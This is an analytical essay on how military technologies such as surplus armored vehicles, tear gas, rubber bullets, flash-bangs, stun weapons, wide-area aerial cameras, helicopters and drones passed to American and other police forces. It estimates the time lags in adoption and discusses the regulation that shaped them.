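
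The table gives both cases in the same form as the night-vision dates.

| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-resistant vehicles | 2007 | By 2013 | At most 6 years | Probably not yet | More than 19 years, if so |
| M16-type rifles | Mid-1960s | By 2009, possibly decades earlier | At most about 44 years | Not established | Not established |

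### Why the inventories are hard to use

A dispute over whether surplus military equipment reduces crime showed how unreliable the transfer records can be. In 2017 an American Economic Association journal published two studies that concluded it does. The Pentagon has more equipment to give away after years of high military spending, so one study compared counties that often received equipment with counties that seldom did, following years of high and low spending. Because that spending depended on events such as the war in Afghanistan rather than on crime in any particular county, the researchers hoped to isolate the effect of the equipment. The Justice Department cited both studies that year to justify lifting restrictions on the program.

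The data came from a 2014 freedom of information request, and the studies used a version that combined all the agencies in each county. Mummolo's commentary on the research, *Re-evaluating police militarization*, explains how county totals can mislead. If crime falls in a city while the suburban departments around it collect military equipment, the county totals would make the equipment appear to have reduced crime. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021), by Gunderson and colleagues, used more detailed audit records and found no evidence that the equipment reduces crime. The apparent benefit disappeared when they analyzed individual agencies.

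Lowande, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, examined 3.8 million archived inventory records in a study summarized in the university's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). In a typical three-month period, more than 15,000 controlled items disappeared from agencies' inventories. Lowande followed individual items through 22 versions of the database and found that departments had returned or destroyed about one in five weapons within five years. Researchers who treated one inventory as a complete history of transfers had therefore used a biased sample.

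Lowande then tested the effect of losing equipment. In 2015 the Obama administration recalled tracked vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets from several hundred departments, while similar departments lost nothing, often for arbitrary reasons. Crime and officer safety were essentially the same in both groups afterward. This design is more convincing than comparing counties because departments did not choose to lose the equipment. But the recall did not cover rifles or MRAPs, so it provides little evidence about the effect of removing those.

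The same defects affect estimates of when equipment arrived. An inventory lists what departments still have, so the oldest shipping date for an item shows only that police had it by then. The Defense Logistics Agency has posted inventories only since late 2016. If a fifth of the guns disappeared every five years, about a third of those shipped in 1991 would still have been listed in 2016, but a small first batch might have been missing entirely. If lags calculated from these lists are wrong, they will be too long.

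The lists are almost useless as a historical record of ordinary goods, because each item was removed once the department owned it. A police force could have received surplus computers or digital cameras in 1998 without appearing in any current file. The rule changes of 2025 and 2026 will make this worse, because ordinary goods are now removed from the records immediately, and departments that take ownership of their guns no longer have to report what happens to them.

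The inventories also contain errors. The one for the end of 2025 includes a future shipping date, December 31, 2026, and utdata found that an earlier version had misclassified a reconnaissance robot as uncontrolled. The earliest date in the 2025 inventory, May 3, 1990, is plausible because the program began around then. Establishing a firm date for a particular technology requires comparing archived inventories and confirming the result with a purchase record or news report.

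### What the presidential orders changed

Presidents have changed the rules for this equipment repeatedly since Ferguson, but the changes have affected supply less than the publicity might suggest. In January 2015 President Obama ordered a review of all federal programs that provide equipment to police, including grants. The review led to a ban on providing tracked armored vehicles, armed aircraft and vehicles, weapons of .50 caliber or more, grenade launchers, bayonets and camouflage uniforms. The surplus program had supplied only three of these. By April 2016 departments had returned 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets. They could keep their MRAPs and Humvees if they justified them and obtained approval.

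President Trump revoked the order in August 2017. Tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again in principle, but grenade launchers did not, because the Pentagon had stopped issuing them in 1999. Congress then banned transfers of bayonets, weaponized tracked combat vehicles, weaponized drones and most grenades in the defense authorization act for 2021. When the Defense Logistics Agency checked, it found 63 banned bayonets, held by five agencies.

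President Biden's order of May 2022 went further on vehicles, requiring departments that wanted an armored vehicle to certify that they would use it only for certain purposes, such as disasters, hostage rescues, active shooters or terrorism. The order also banned silencers, and the agency took back 240 of them. The certification rule may have discouraged some requests, but the agency does not report how many vehicles departments went without.

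Trump rescinded that order in January 2025, and by February 5 the agency had dropped the vehicle restrictions and made silencers available again. An order in April told the Pentagon and the Justice Department to increase the supply of surplus to local police. In August the Defense Logistics Agency moved police ahead of the other special programs in the queue. Joy (2026), in *36 states attend LESO seminar in Battle Creek*, reports a significant increase in the share of police requests that succeed and says officials want more agencies to take part over the coming year.

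A president can give police higher priority for surplus equipment, but the amount available still depends on what the armed forces discard. Police received property with an original value of $164 million in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $293 million in 2019. Most of the new rules came too late to affect the 2025 figure, so it is not a fair test of them, but removing restrictions did not immediately produce another surge in transfers like the one after the Iraq war.

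The surplus program therefore has fewer restrictions than it did in 2022, although the 2021 law still applies and local governments must approve requests for controlled equipment. Law Officer's *1033 Military Equipment Program Targeted Again By Congress* (March 2026) reported that a Georgia congressman was renewing a legislative challenge to the program.

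## Manufacturers seeking new buyers: tear gas and other less-lethal weapons

Manufacturers also sell military products directly to police. They have the most reason to seek police customers when a war ends, because military orders collapse but the factories remain. Officers leaving the service also need work, and they know the products well. Less-lethal weapons, which are less likely to kill than firearms, are an obvious product to offer because police often want something between a baton and a gun.

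Tear gas is the best-documented example. American police began testing it within three years of the end of the First World War, and hundreds of cities had it by the end of 1923. However, police in Paris had used tear gas before the war.

### The Paris police and the French army

Tear gas is a loose name for several chemicals that irritate the eyes and airways. The French army became interested in them after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, when its engineers were studying how to drive defenders out of fortresses. An 1899 Hague declaration, which France had signed, banned projectiles designed to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". According to The Trench's *From irritant to tear-gas*, a secret army commission began looking in November 1905 for chemicals outside the ban. It tested about 30 and chose ethyl bromoacetate, a liquid whose vapor is intensely irritating in a closed room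 but has little effect outdoors. From 1909 military engineers experimented with grenades and a launcher, but the army does not seem to have issued any of them before the First World War.

The Paris police adopted the same chemical, ethyl bromoacetate, because of a gang of violent robbers. In April 1912, more than 500 people surrounded a house near the city where the gang's leader, Jules Bonnot, was shooting at anyone who moved. Police eventually dynamited the house. The next day their chief, Louis Lépine, asked the city's laboratory for a chemical that could subdue barricaded criminals gently. The Trench argues that the commission of civilians and soldiers who chose and tested the chemical probably drew on the army's secret work, because they took only five months.

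The police adopted a flare pistol that fired small canisters of the liquid, and they first used it in March 1913 to remove a disturbed young person. They rejected a hand grenade because its brass casing threw dangerous splinters. They also received a larger gun that could fire a shell through a door, but found it too complicated to use in a siege.

French soldiers fired tear gas at German troops in Alsace in late August 1914, possibly with guns borrowed from the police. In another account, a conscripted policeman came back from leave with some grenades. French police had first used tear gas about 17 months before the army did, so the first-use lag is negative. Counting from the army's research in 1905 would give a positive lag of more than seven years, but that measures from research rather than field use. Neither figure describes this case very well, because the army and the police borrowed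 from each other.

Lépine wanted the gas for sieges and had no plans to use it on crowds. French police first used it to break up a protest in November 1938, when they drove strikers out of a Renault factory.

### American veterans and their customers

The United States entered the war in April 1917, and its Army created the Chemical Warfare Service to manage gas weapons and defenses. After the armistice of November 1918 the service had no obvious purpose, and the Army's chief of staff wanted to close it.

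Secretary of War Newton Baker and General John Pershing, who had commanded the American forces in France, opposed using gas on civilians at home. They knew what chemical weapons had done on the battlefield. *As Is Proper in Republican Form of Government* (Faith, 2010) recounts that in February 1919 the War Department forbade the Chemical Warfare Service to give chemical weapons to military or civilian law enforcement. That fall, a general requested tear gas grenades for troops policing a steel strike in Gary, Indiana. The department approved the request but later reversed its decision, and the soldiers had to return the grenades unused.

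General Amos Fries, who led the Chemical Warfare Service, wanted to change public opinion of gas. In 1919 he recruited former chemical officers, by then working in law, publishing and industry, to write articles and lobby Congress. They argued that gas was humane because only 1,221 of the 70,552 American soldiers gassed in the war had died, or less than 2%. Faith points out that these figures came from hospitals and so missed men who died on the battlefield. The figures also covered every war gas, including the deadliest, so they were poor evidence about tear gas.

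Demonstrations for the police probably did more to sell it. *Tear Gas* (Feigenbaum, 2017) describes one in Philadelphia in July 1921, organized by an old colleague of Fries who invited reporters to watch. Police tried three times to capture six men armed with 150 tear gas bombs, and each time retreated weeping. Police officials told the New York Times that the test had proved the gas's value. According to Distillations' *A Tear Gas Tale* (2017), Chicago's police had already announced in January that they would adopt tear gas bombs, and New York's riot battalion tested grenades on Long Island. The Washington Post reports that in August Fries tear-gassed 60 visiting Girl Scouts, including one of his daughters, to show the press how harmless the gas was.

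All of this happened before the War Department lifted its ban. The ban restricted the Chemical Warfare Service, so it presumably did not stop veterans from selling gas privately. But according to Distillations, the service itself oversaw tests and sales to police in 1921, which suggests that officers did not follow the ban strictly.

Baker left office in March 1921, and his successor, John Weeks, did not share his objections. That summer the Army sent tear gas and specialist troops to a miners' strike in West Virginia but never used the gas. The department revoked the ban late in the year. In November the Chemical Warfare Service issued instructions for using chemicals against "mobs". It advised leaving people a way to escape, but the weapons it suggested included mortar rounds and bombs dropped from aircraft. The department restored the ban in January 1922 and lifted it in July, once it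 was satisfied that a treaty under negotiation would not prohibit gas grenades. Baker's and Pershing's opposition therefore held up official help for less than three years, and may have delayed the police even less.

### From demonstrations to regular use

American police probably first used tear gas in an actual operation in late 1921. *Noxious Tear-Gas Bomb Mightier in Peace than in War* (Edwardson, 1924) quotes Chicago's chief of detectives as saying that gas bombs had scattered several thousand people during a stockyards strike. A later annotator thinks he meant the strike of December 1921. A firmer date is June 1922, when police in Jackson, Michigan, fired tear gas at a crowd that was trying to lynch a prisoner.

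By the end of 1923 more than 600 cities had tear gas, according to Distillations. Edwardson lists New York, Chicago and Pittsburgh among the buyers, along with hundreds of smaller communities. His article reads like an advertisement, but the two accounts roughly agree. Police did not always use the gas as soon as they had it. Pittsburgh's police had kept grenades for some time before they first fired one, at a gunman barricaded in a hotel room.

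Many of the sellers had worked on gas during the war. Lee Lewis, a chemistry professor and former officer of the Chemical Warfare Service, designed a copper grenade about the size of a baseball. *Tear Gas Bomb Highly Successful In Police Activity Against Crime*, an enthusiastic newspaper article of the period, reported that Chicago and every other department that had seen the grenade had adopted it. Colonel B. C. Goss, another veteran, founded the Lake Erie Chemical Company. Fries gave samples to companies like these, and the Army's Edgewood Arsenal tested their products.

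In 1931 Goss complained that National Guard units were hurting his business by giving grenades to almost any police department or prison that asked. The federal office in charge of the Guard then told the units to stop. A manufacturer that depends on police customers may thus try to stop the military from giving them surplus supplies.

Strikes kept up demand. Carlsson's *1934 Strike Tear Gas Competition* quotes a vice president of Federal Laboratories, a Pittsburgh munitions maker, who told his sales staff that labor trouble was coming all over the country and that 1934 "may be a very beautiful one for all our men". Two Senate subcommittees investigated the industry's sales practices during the 1930s.

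Tear gas was easier than most weapons to transfer to police. Soldiers soon had masks, but people in a crowd rarely did, so it worked better for police than it had in battle. Unusually, police also had more legal freedom than soldiers to use it, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited gas in war without restricting its use at home. Other weapons may therefore not spread as quickly.

### Counting the years for tear gas

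The American lag is seven or eight years from the first battlefield use in 1914, depending on whether the Chicago account is correct. It is four or five years if counted from American entry into the war in 1917. The 1914 start fits the definition, which covers any country's armed forces, but American police bought the gas from American veterans of the war, who could not have sold it to them before the United States joined.

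The result changes again if each chemical is counted as a separate technology. Chloroacetophenone, or CN, became the standard American police tear gas. German chemists had first made the powder in the nineteenth century, and American chemists developed it as a weapon near the end of the war, too late to use it in battle, so CN has no wartime use from which to measure a lag. Armed forces began using its eventual replacement, CS, in the late 1950s. UMass Lowell's *Issues in Criminal Justice and Technology* lists both chemicals among those that American police used against civil rights and antiwar protesters, so the lag for CS was probably about a decade or less. Soldiers had also gone back to tear gas by then, and The New York Review of Books dates the American decision to use it in Vietnam to late 1963.

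The date of spread is an estimate because nobody seems to have surveyed departments at the time. Departments in 600 cities, including New York and Chicago, very probably employed a quarter of local officers. Later surveys can be misleading. Reaves and Goldberg (2000), in *Local Police Departments 1997*, reported that only 3% of departments authorized tear gas, but the question concerned weapons for officers' personal use. A department that stored tear gas for riots could truthfully have answered no.

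| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear gas, France | 1914 | 1913 | About −1 year | Not established | Not established |
| Tear gas, United States, from first battlefield use | 1914 | By 1922, probably 1921 | 7 or 8 years | Probably by 1923 | About 9 years |
| Tear gas, United States, from US entry into the war | 1917 | By 1922, probably 1921 | 4 or 5 years | Probably by 1923 | About 6 years |

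### Rubber and plastic bullets

The unrest of the 1960s created a new market for weapons that would stop people without killing them. According to UMass Lowell, manufacturers rushed devices into production and cared more about profit than about whether the devices worked. One product of the late 1960s was a wooden bullet that police were supposed to bounce off the ground into a crowd. It came from Hong Kong, where the colonial police had used it against rioters.

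The British Army borrowed the idea for Northern Ireland, introducing rubber bullets in 1970 and plastic ones in 1973. Soldiers fired tens of thousands of them over the following years. The local police force, the Royal Ulster Constabulary, was firing plastic bullets by 1981, so the first-use lag is at most 11 years from the first rubber bullets, or eight from the first plastic ones. If wooden bullets count as the same technology, police had it first and the lag is negative.

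Some forces have acquired these weapons without using them. London police had plastic bullets ready during the Broadwater Farm riot of 1985 but did not fire any. *Local Police Departments, 2013* (Reaves 2015) found that 37% of US departments authorized "soft projectiles", a broader category than rubber and plastic bullets. Every department serving a million or more people authorized them, but only 21% of those serving fewer than 2,500 did. If the departments that authorized them were of average size for their population group, they employed about 77% of local officers. These weapons had clearly spread by 2013, and they may have passed the one-quarter threshold decades earlier.

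| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubber and plastic bullets | 1970 | By 1981 | At most 11 years; negative if wooden bullets count | By 2013 in the United States, as soft projectiles | At most 43 years |

### Flash-bang grenades

A flash-bang, or stun grenade, makes a blinding flash and an extremely loud noise, which disorient people in a room for a few seconds while a team enters. It was developed in the 1970s for the Special Air Service, the British Army's special forces regiment. In October 1977 two of the regiment's soldiers took stun grenades to Mogadishu, Somalia, and helped GSG-9, the German police unit, storm a hijacked airliner.

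Police therefore took part in one of the first known operations with flash-bangs. If that operation counts, the lag is close to zero, although the police were abroad and had soldiers' help. American police took somewhat longer. Los Angeles officers were using flash-bangs on raids by the mid-1980s, and California's supreme court ruled on the practice in 1987. Contact between elite units that trained for the same kind of work seems to have mattered more here than a sales campaign.

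By 1997, according to Reaves and Goldberg, 11% of American departments authorized flash-bangs, and those departments employed 55% of local officers. The two figures differ because the departments that needed flash-bangs tended to be large. About a fifth of departments, employing 72% of officers, were responsible for tactical operations, the work of SWAT teams. Flash-bangs had therefore already passed the one-quarter threshold.

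| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-bang grenades | By 1977 | 1977 in West Germany; by the mid-1980s in the United States | About 0; up to about 10 years in the United States | By 1997 | About 20 years or less |

### Acoustic hailing devices

Acoustic hailing devices are loudspeakers that send sound in a fairly narrow beam. They can carry a spoken warning over hundreds of meters, and at close range their alarm tone is painful and can damage hearing. After suicide bombers in a small boat attacked the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, the US Navy wanted a way to challenge approaching vessels from farther away. An American company developed the best-known model, the Long Range Acoustic Device (LRAD), and the military was using it by about 2003.

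New York's police bought the device in 2004, before the Republican National Convention, and presented it as a way to make announcements to crowds. Pittsburgh police used its alarm tone on protesters at the G20 summit in September 2009. The lag is therefore about one year if the device counts as a loudspeaker and about six if it counts as a weapon. Having both uses probably made it easier to sell, because a city council that would hesitate over a new weapon may approve a better public address system.

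The manufacturer sold its devices to New York before military demand ended, while American troops were still fighting in Iraq. How widely the devices have spread is unclear because Reaves gives no separate figure for them.

| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic hailing devices | About 2003 | By 2009 as a weapon, possibly 2004 for announcements | At most about 6 years, possibly 1 | Not established | Not established |

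### Electric stun weapons

Electric stun weapons show how a less-lethal weapon can spread among police without first being developed for war. Jack Cover, an American physicist, invented the Taser in the early 1970s for civilian and police use. It fires two darts attached to wires and sends a current through them. Cover's version used gunpowder to launch the darts, so federal regulators classified it as a firearm, which made it harder to sell to the public. Los Angeles police were using it by about 1980, some 20 years before American soldiers received Tasers in the early 2000s.

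Reaves and Goldberg found that in 1997 only 8% of departments authorized electrical devices, a category that also included hand-held stun guns. But these departments employed 27% of local officers, just over the one-quarter threshold. Among departments serving a million or more people, 44% authorized the devices. In 2000, after 20 years of police use, the share of all departments was still only 7%. Reaves shows that it then rose very quickly.

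| Population served | Departments authorizing stun weapons, 2000 | 2007 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 6% | 56% | 79% |
| 10,000 to 49,999 | 9% | 68% | 84% |
| 50,000 to 249,999 | 18% | 77% | 88% |
| 250,000 or more | 25% | 89% | 91% |
| All departments | 7% | 60% | 81% |

The main change was in the product. In the 1990s a new company, now called Axon, replaced the gunpowder with compressed nitrogen, so its weapon no longer counted as a firearm under federal law. In 1999 it introduced a stronger model for police that made muscles contract involuntarily, which could stop someone who could ignore pain. A smaller, lighter version followed in 2003. The company also paid serving police officers to train others, much as the tear gas companies had relied on veterans. The better weapon and the marketing arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

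Most departments added stun weapons to the options they already had, so the weapons do not seem to have filled a gap between the baton and the gun. In 2000, 91% of departments already authorized pepper spray and 88% authorized batons, and both figures were about the same in 2013. A department can authorize a weapon without buying one for every officer, so these percentages do not show how many officers carried one.

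A forecaster in 2000 who knew only the date stun weapons were first used and their record since then would probably have predicted slow growth. By 2007, most departments had authorized them. The one-quarter threshold would not have helped, because adoption by a few large departments had pushed stun weapons past it before the rapid growth began. For a product that is still improving, the date of first use may be of very little use in predicting when an ordinary department will adopt it.

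| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric stun weapons | Early 2000s | By about 1980 | About −20 years | By 1997 | Negative |

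## From military engineers to police contractors: surveillance aircraft and drones

The veterans who sold tear gas in the 1920s offered police a product that the Army had made. An engineer who leaves the military can also rebuild a military system from cheaper parts and sell it to police as a service. Police then don't have to wait for surplus equipment, and the engineer knows what the military version did well. Few departments have money for an unproven system, though, so the first flights are often free or a donor pays for them.

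A camera that photographs a whole city from an airplane passed from military engineers to police contractors. Police were testing it about five years after Marines first used one in Iraq, but it has never become ordinary police equipment. Helicopters and drones reached police by other routes and spread much further.

### How a wide-area camera works

A normal aerial camera can zoom in on one person and lose sight of everything around them, or take in a whole neighborhood too coarsely to pick anyone out. Defense Media Network quotes a researcher from the Air Force Research Laboratory who said this made such cameras a poor fit for the insurgency in Iraq.

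A wide-area camera consists of several cameras that photograph adjoining patches of ground at once. *Implementation and Automation of Imaging Technologies for Angel Fire*, a project page from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists the other main parts of the military system: a stabilized mount, navigation sensors, and software that matches the pictures to a map and compresses them for transmission. The matching keeps a street corner in the same place on the screen while the airplane circles overhead.

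The version that police tried took a 192-megapixel picture of 25 square miles every second from 12,000 feet, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Wide net, big problems cast by new police tools*. Each pixel covered a square almost two feet across, so a person appeared as a single dot. Analysts could not recognize faces or tell men from women.

But they could follow the dot. An analyst would start with a reported crime, find the dots at that place and time, and run the pictures backward to see where those people had come from and forward to see where they went. After one murder in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, analysts traced people involved from 45 minutes before the shooting until three and a half hours after it. To get a name, police needed another source, such as a street camera the person had passed or a house they had entered. Police did not need a suspect in advance, because the system had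 already recorded everyone outdoors.

### From Iraq to Dayton

The work started in 2004 at the Air Force Institute of Technology, on Wright-Patterson Air Force Base near Dayton, Ohio. Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, taught there, and David Trexler was one of his students. They and other researchers tried to build a system that would detect changes along supply routes and warn troops about roadside bombs. The Marine Corps heard about it and paid for more development. The project then moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which worked on it with Los Alamos National Laboratory under the name Angel Fire.

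Angel Fire was probably first used in the field in 2007. According to Nextgov's *Air Force continues advanced surveillance aircraft funding in Afghanistan* (2012), the Marines decided to back the system after a demonstration in California in 2006. Engineers were still collecting development data that December (Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, *Data Collection Supports Sensors Development*, 2006). By October 2007, Marines in Iraq were replaying its pictures of streets they were about to patrol (Doyle, *Spy tech caught in battle*, 2007). The Army had a rival system, Constant Hawk, which StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2007) compares with Angel Fire. Constant Hawk seems likely to have reached Iraq first, which would make the date of first military use about a year earlier.

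One Air Force unit flew more than 600 Angel Fire missions with four airplanes in seven months of 2008. Zachary (2009), in *Angel Fire surveillance a key tactical asset*, reports that the crews traced bombs to their origins and watched over patrols. They also monitored protests and a public ceremony for signs of trouble, much as a police department might want to do with the same airplane.

McNutt retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel and founded Persistent Surveillance Systems in Dayton. Trexler, who had tested the cameras over Ramadi and Fallujah, became its director of operations. McNutt told the Dayton Daily News that the company's system was as good as the Pentagon's at a tenth of the cost, with prices starting at $1.5 million and running costs of about $2,000 an hour. These figures come from the seller, but a large saving is plausible because the company used off-the-shelf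 cameras and computers.

Persistent Surveillance Systems made most of its early flights over Ciudad Juárez and other Mexican cities, for clients it did not identify. The company now lists the Mexican government among its past customers on its website, along with US drug and border agencies. A Mexican police force may therefore have used the system before any American department did.

In 2012 the company flew over Compton, California, and made test flights for the police in Dayton. During one of the Dayton flights, officers answered a burglary call and found the burglar gone. Analysts went back through the images, saw what looked like someone loading stolen goods into a truck, and tracked the truck to its destination. Police eventually made an arrest.

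The department then wanted to buy 120 more hours of flights for $120,000. That is $1,000 an hour, half the running cost McNutt quoted, so the company was presumably offering a discount to win its first American city. Residents and the American Civil Liberties Union objected, and Nan Whaley, a city commissioner who later became mayor, thought the price was too high for so little flying. The city manager dropped the proposal in 2013 before the commission could vote on it.

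### Baltimore's undisclosed flights

Baltimore's police started using the airplane in January 2016 without telling the city's elected leaders. Morris (2016), in *Baltimore's All-Seeing "Eye in the Sky" Will Stay in Service*, reports that the Texan philanthropists Laura and John Arnold gave $120,000, which reached the police through a private community foundation. Dayton's proposal had failed partly because of its price and partly because residents heard about it beforehand, and private money and secrecy removed both obstacles in Baltimore.

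By August the company had made about 100 flights and taken more than a million pictures in 314 hours. At $2,000 an hour, that much flying would have cost over $600,000, five times the donation. Unless other donors contributed, the company must have covered most of the cost itself, perhaps because a success in one large city would have helped it sell to others.

Journalists revealed the flights that summer, and the police ended the program after a public backlash. The Police Foundation, a research group now called the National Policing Institute, reviewed 64 flights and 105 cases from June to August. According to Baltimore Fishbowl, it concluded that the program had not been secret, which is hard to reconcile with elected leaders not knowing about it. In its summary, the National Policing Institute (2017) says the flights could help police solve more crimes at lower cost, but calls for a more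 rigorous evaluation before other cities copy them.

Nobody could do that evaluation with the 2016 data because the police had kept such poor records. A later Baltimore Sun investigation, cited by the Pulitzer Center, found that the pictures may have helped close one of roughly 100 murder cases from the period.

### The public trial of 2020

The second Baltimore program was much more open. The city's spending board approved a contract on April 1, 2020, and flights began a month later. The program was planned to last 180 days and target murders, nonfatal shootings, armed robberies and carjackings, according to the Schaefer Center's *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (2020), an early survey of residents. Arnold Ventures, the Arnolds' philanthropic company, paid the $3.7 million cost. The Policing Project at New York University explains that the company also required independent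 evaluations.

The company had planned to fly three airplanes over most of the city, but it began with one, added a second almost two months later and never used the third. It also flew only in daylight. As a result, the program produced evidence for 10% of the crimes it was meant to help solve, according to a preliminary evaluation by the research organization RAND (2021).

The city had 778 target crimes in the first three months, May to July, according to police department figures reported by the Daily Herald. Only 181 happened while an airplane was flying, and 96 of those were within its view. Analysts examined 81. Police had made arrests in 17 of these cases, or 21%, compared with 113 of the other 697, or 16%. At the lower rate, police would have made arrests in 13 of the 81 cases, so the apparent benefit was four cases, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

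RAND made a better comparison by looking at crimes still unsolved after a day, since police solve many crimes at the scene or within hours, when an aerial picture adds little. Police later solved the crimes with aerial evidence at a rate seven percentage points higher than similar cases without it, a statistically significant difference. RAND estimated that the program may have helped solve 11 additional serious crimes in six months, or one for every $336,000 that Arnold Ventures spent.

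Even this estimate might be too high or too low for the city as a whole. Detectives who spent time on cases with pictures had less time for other cases, and criminals could have waited until dark. RAND planned to study such effects and publish a full assessment in April 2022, but it doesn't seem to have done so. There is fairly good evidence that the pictures helped with some difficult cases, but very little about whether they reduced crime.

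The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Program* found that the police mostly kept their promises about privacy, with a few significant exceptions. 1619 Education describes a court filing in which the police department's lawyers admitted that analysts had tracked one vehicle on multiple days.

In January 2021, Arnold Ventures (2021) announced that it would not invest further in the program. Without that money, Baltimore would have had to pay for the flights itself. A federal appeals court ruled against the program later that year.

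The date of first use depends on how strictly one applies the rule excluding trials. Dayton's flights in 2012 were tests, although they led to arrests. Baltimore also called its 2016 program a trial, but detectives used it on real cases for months, so 2016 is the safer date.

| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-area aerial cameras | 2007, possibly 2006 | By 2016; 2012 if test flights count | About 9 years, or 5 with test flights | Not yet | More than 19 years |

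### Police helicopters

McNutt said that one of his airplanes could cover as much ground as 800 police helicopters. Police departments had been buying helicopters for more than half a century by then. American forces first used them in the field in 1944, to rescue men stranded behind Japanese lines in Burma. New York's police had a Bell 47 by 1948, two years after regulators approved the model for civilian use, so the first-use lag is about four years. The military had paid for much of the early development, but New York bought a civilian model through an ordinary commercial sale.

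Helicopters are the most extreme example of a technology that very few departments own but many officers can call on. Reaves and Goldberg found that only 1% of local departments had helicopters in 1997, but those departments employed 29% of officers. Helicopters had therefore passed the one-quarter threshold by 1997, 53 years after their use in Burma, and may have passed it decades earlier.

The cost of flying kept most police departments from having aircraft. Langton (2009), in *Aviation Units in Large Law Enforcement Agencies, 2007*, counted 201 aviation units in agencies with 100 or more officers. They had almost 900 helicopters and airplanes and about 3,400 staff, or 17 people per unit, but the average unit flew a total of only about five hours a day. Four in five agencies of that size had no aviation unit, and a town with ten officers could not have afforded one.

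| Technology | Military field use | First police use | First-use lag | Spread | Spread lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopters | 1944 | By 1948 | About 4 years | By 1997, possibly decades earlier | At most 53 years |

### Large drones at the border

Drones reached American law enforcement by two separate routes, which news reports often conflate. The first was through large aircraft like the Predator, which the American military flew over Bosnia in 1995. Its manufacturer sold a bigger model, the Predator B, to US Customs and Border Protection, which began flying it in 2005. Eyes to the Sky, a history of police aviation, includes a photograph of the agency's officers at the controls in 2006.

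That gives a lag of about ten years for a camera drone of this size. The lag would be much longer counting from the simpler reconnaissance drones that the United States flew over Vietnam. The transfer was a direct sale of a military design, with few changes other than leaving off the weapons.

Local police have sometimes borrowed these aircraft. In 2011 a North Dakota sheriff asked the border agency for help finding three armed men on a farm, and the agency sent a Predator B. But borrowing a drone for a day is not really adopting it, and large drones are too expensive for almost any department to buy.

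### Small drones from the consumer market

The other line consists of drones that an officer can carry in the trunk of a car. Soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War had a version called the Pointer, a hand-launched model airplane with a camera. American police departments were starting drone programs by 2009. According to Smart Cities Dive, about 150 agencies started programs between 2009 and 2015, and more than 700 others followed within the next few years.

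The lag is at most 18 years when measured from the Pointer, but that measurement makes sense only if police got their drones from the military, and mostly they didn't. In *Public Safety Drones, 3rd Edition*, Gettinger (2020) used news reports, aviation records and local government documents to identify 1,578 state and local agencies with drones, 1,103 of them in law enforcement. Most of the agencies' drones were consumer models or slightly better ones for professional photographers.

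The Chinese company DJI, which sells camera drones to hobbyists, had supplied at least 924 of these agencies. Gettinger knew the manufacturer for about two thirds of the total, and DJI had supplied close to nine in ten of those. The next company, Yuneec, had supplied 46. DJI helped pay for the study, which counted only drones that agencies had disclosed, but either fact seems unlikely to explain a lead that large.

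Consumer drones navigate by GPS, which the American military built, and soldiers had shown that a small flying camera was useful. But the cheap batteries, cameras and motion sensors that made these drones affordable came from phones and other consumer products. Soldiers have since bought consumer drones too. If the technology is defined as the small quadcopter sold at a hobbyist's price, police had it at about the same time as soldiers or earlier, so the lag is close to zero or negative.

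Price probably explains most of the difference between these drones and McNutt's camera. Among the 283 agencies whose purchases Gettinger could trace, the median agency spent $12,000 on equipment, less than a day of flying cost in Baltimore at $2,000 an hour. Few agencies paid even that from their regular budgets.

| How the agency got its drones | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Donation | 118 |
| Grant | 80 |
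| Seized assets and other funds | 53 |
| Regular budget | 32 |

A police department can get a donated drone past a city council as easily as a donated surveillance flight, and it can afford to keep using the drone after the donor's support ends.

There is no good date for the spread of small drones. Gettinger found 559 municipal police departments with drones, about 5% of the country's local departments, but gave no figure for their share of officers. By October 2025, almost every major metropolitan area had at least one law enforcement agency with drones, according to Axios' *AI drones are America's newest cops* (2025). Seattle's police had none, although three neighboring departments and the state patrol did. Drones have very probably passed the one-quarter threshold, given how many big cities have them, but without a survey of officers this is a guess.

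### The aviation regulator

Police can buy drones from a shop, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides how they may fly them. Until 2016, each department needed its own authorization. That year, a general FAA rule began allowing trained pilots to fly small drones within their sight. The surge in new programs started at the same time, but consumer drones were also getting better and cheaper, so the rule doesn't fully explain it.

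Flying a drone beyond the pilot's sight remained difficult. Federal rules require pilots to watch for other aircraft and avoid them, which a pilot across town cannot do by eye. A department that wanted to fly this way needed a waiver and often had to post an observer on a rooftop as well. These requirements mattered most for "drone as first responder" programs, in which a drone takes off from a fixed launchpad when an emergency call comes in and sends back video before officers arrive. The police in Chula Vista, California, started the first such program in 2018. Software increasingly does much of the flying.

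For years the FAA reviewed each application individually, which could take months. At the end of 2024, Fort Wayne, Indiana, got a waiver in five weeks, which was fast enough for Government Technology to report as news. In April 2025 the agency replaced this process with a standard one. Departments now ask for a packet by email and fill in a checklist of hazards that the FAA has already studied. The first applications arrived on April 15, and the FAA approved several within three days, according to DroneXL (2026), a trade news site.

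According to the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), the new waiver lasts 48 months and covers flights by day or night. About 87% of applicants choose the version that generally keeps the drone below 200 feet or close to buildings and trees, where airplanes rarely fly. The rest have equipment that detects other aircraft, which lets them fly at up to 400 feet.

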